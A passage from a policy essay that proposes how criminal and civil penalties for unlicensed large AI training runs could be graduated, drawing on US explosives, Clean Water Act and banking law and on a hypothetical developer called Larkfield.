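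A narrower offense could be modeled on an existing explosives law. That law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a bomb if the teacher intends the information to help with a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular student plans one. A training law could likewise punish an engineer who gives Larkfield instructions while knowing about its illegal run, but not a professor who publishes the same method in a journal.

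ControlAI's proposed offense of pursuing automated AI research might cover a paper that explains how to automate experiments. British judges could do no more than interpret such a ban narrowly, so Parliament should write an explicit exception for publishing into the statute.

### Keeping prison for the worst cases

A legislature can provide for both fines and prison. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare their findings to "the responsive regulation strategy advocated by Braithwaite", an Australian criminologist. Under this strategy, a regulator starts with advice and warnings, then moves up to fines, prosecution and loss of a license if a company keeps breaking the rules.

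The US Clean Water Act, which requires a permit to discharge pollution into rivers, has graduated penalties that a training law could adapt.

| Violation of the Clean Water Act | Maximum penalty for a first offense | Possible equivalent for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Any discharge without a permit | Civil penalty for each day, with no need to prove fault | An accidental excess or a late report |
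| Negligent discharge | 1 year in prison | A careless excess, with a larger civil penalty and no prison |
| Knowing discharge | 3 years | Knowingly training above the limit without a license |
| Knowingly putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years | Continuing after tests or an official order have identified a specific danger |

The maximum prison terms double for a second conviction. The government uses civil enforcement far more often than criminal prosecution. In fiscal year 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency concluded about 1,850 civil cases under all the laws it enforces and charged 121 criminal defendants.

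The table treats negligence differently from the act because of cases like *United States v. Hanousek* (1999). Edward Hanousek supervised work on an Alaskan railroad. While Hanousek was off duty at home, a backhoe operator hit an oil pipeline, and oil spilled into a river. An appeals court upheld Hanousek's conviction and six-month prison sentence, holding that ordinary carelessness in supervising the project was enough. Under an AI law with the same standard, a manager could go to prison because someone on her team had miscounted the operations in a training run.

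Banking law uses prison to enforce civil orders. Regulators can ban a person from the industry without a conviction, and anyone who knowingly works at a bank without permission after being banned can face up to five years in prison. A similar rule would work for Larkfield's managers if they had already lost their license. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the managers knew about the ban and ran a training job anyway, which is much easier than proving that a run passed 10^25 FLOP.

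Starting with warnings and fines, and prosecuting only if they fail, works only if the regulator gets a second chance. A paper mill that ignores a warning can be fined the next month, but a developer who secretly builds a dangerous system may do all the harm in one run. The regulator would also have no order to enforce against a company it had never heard of. Prosecutors should therefore be able to bring charges without waiting for warnings or fines when someone knowingly hides an unlicensed run, even for a first offense.
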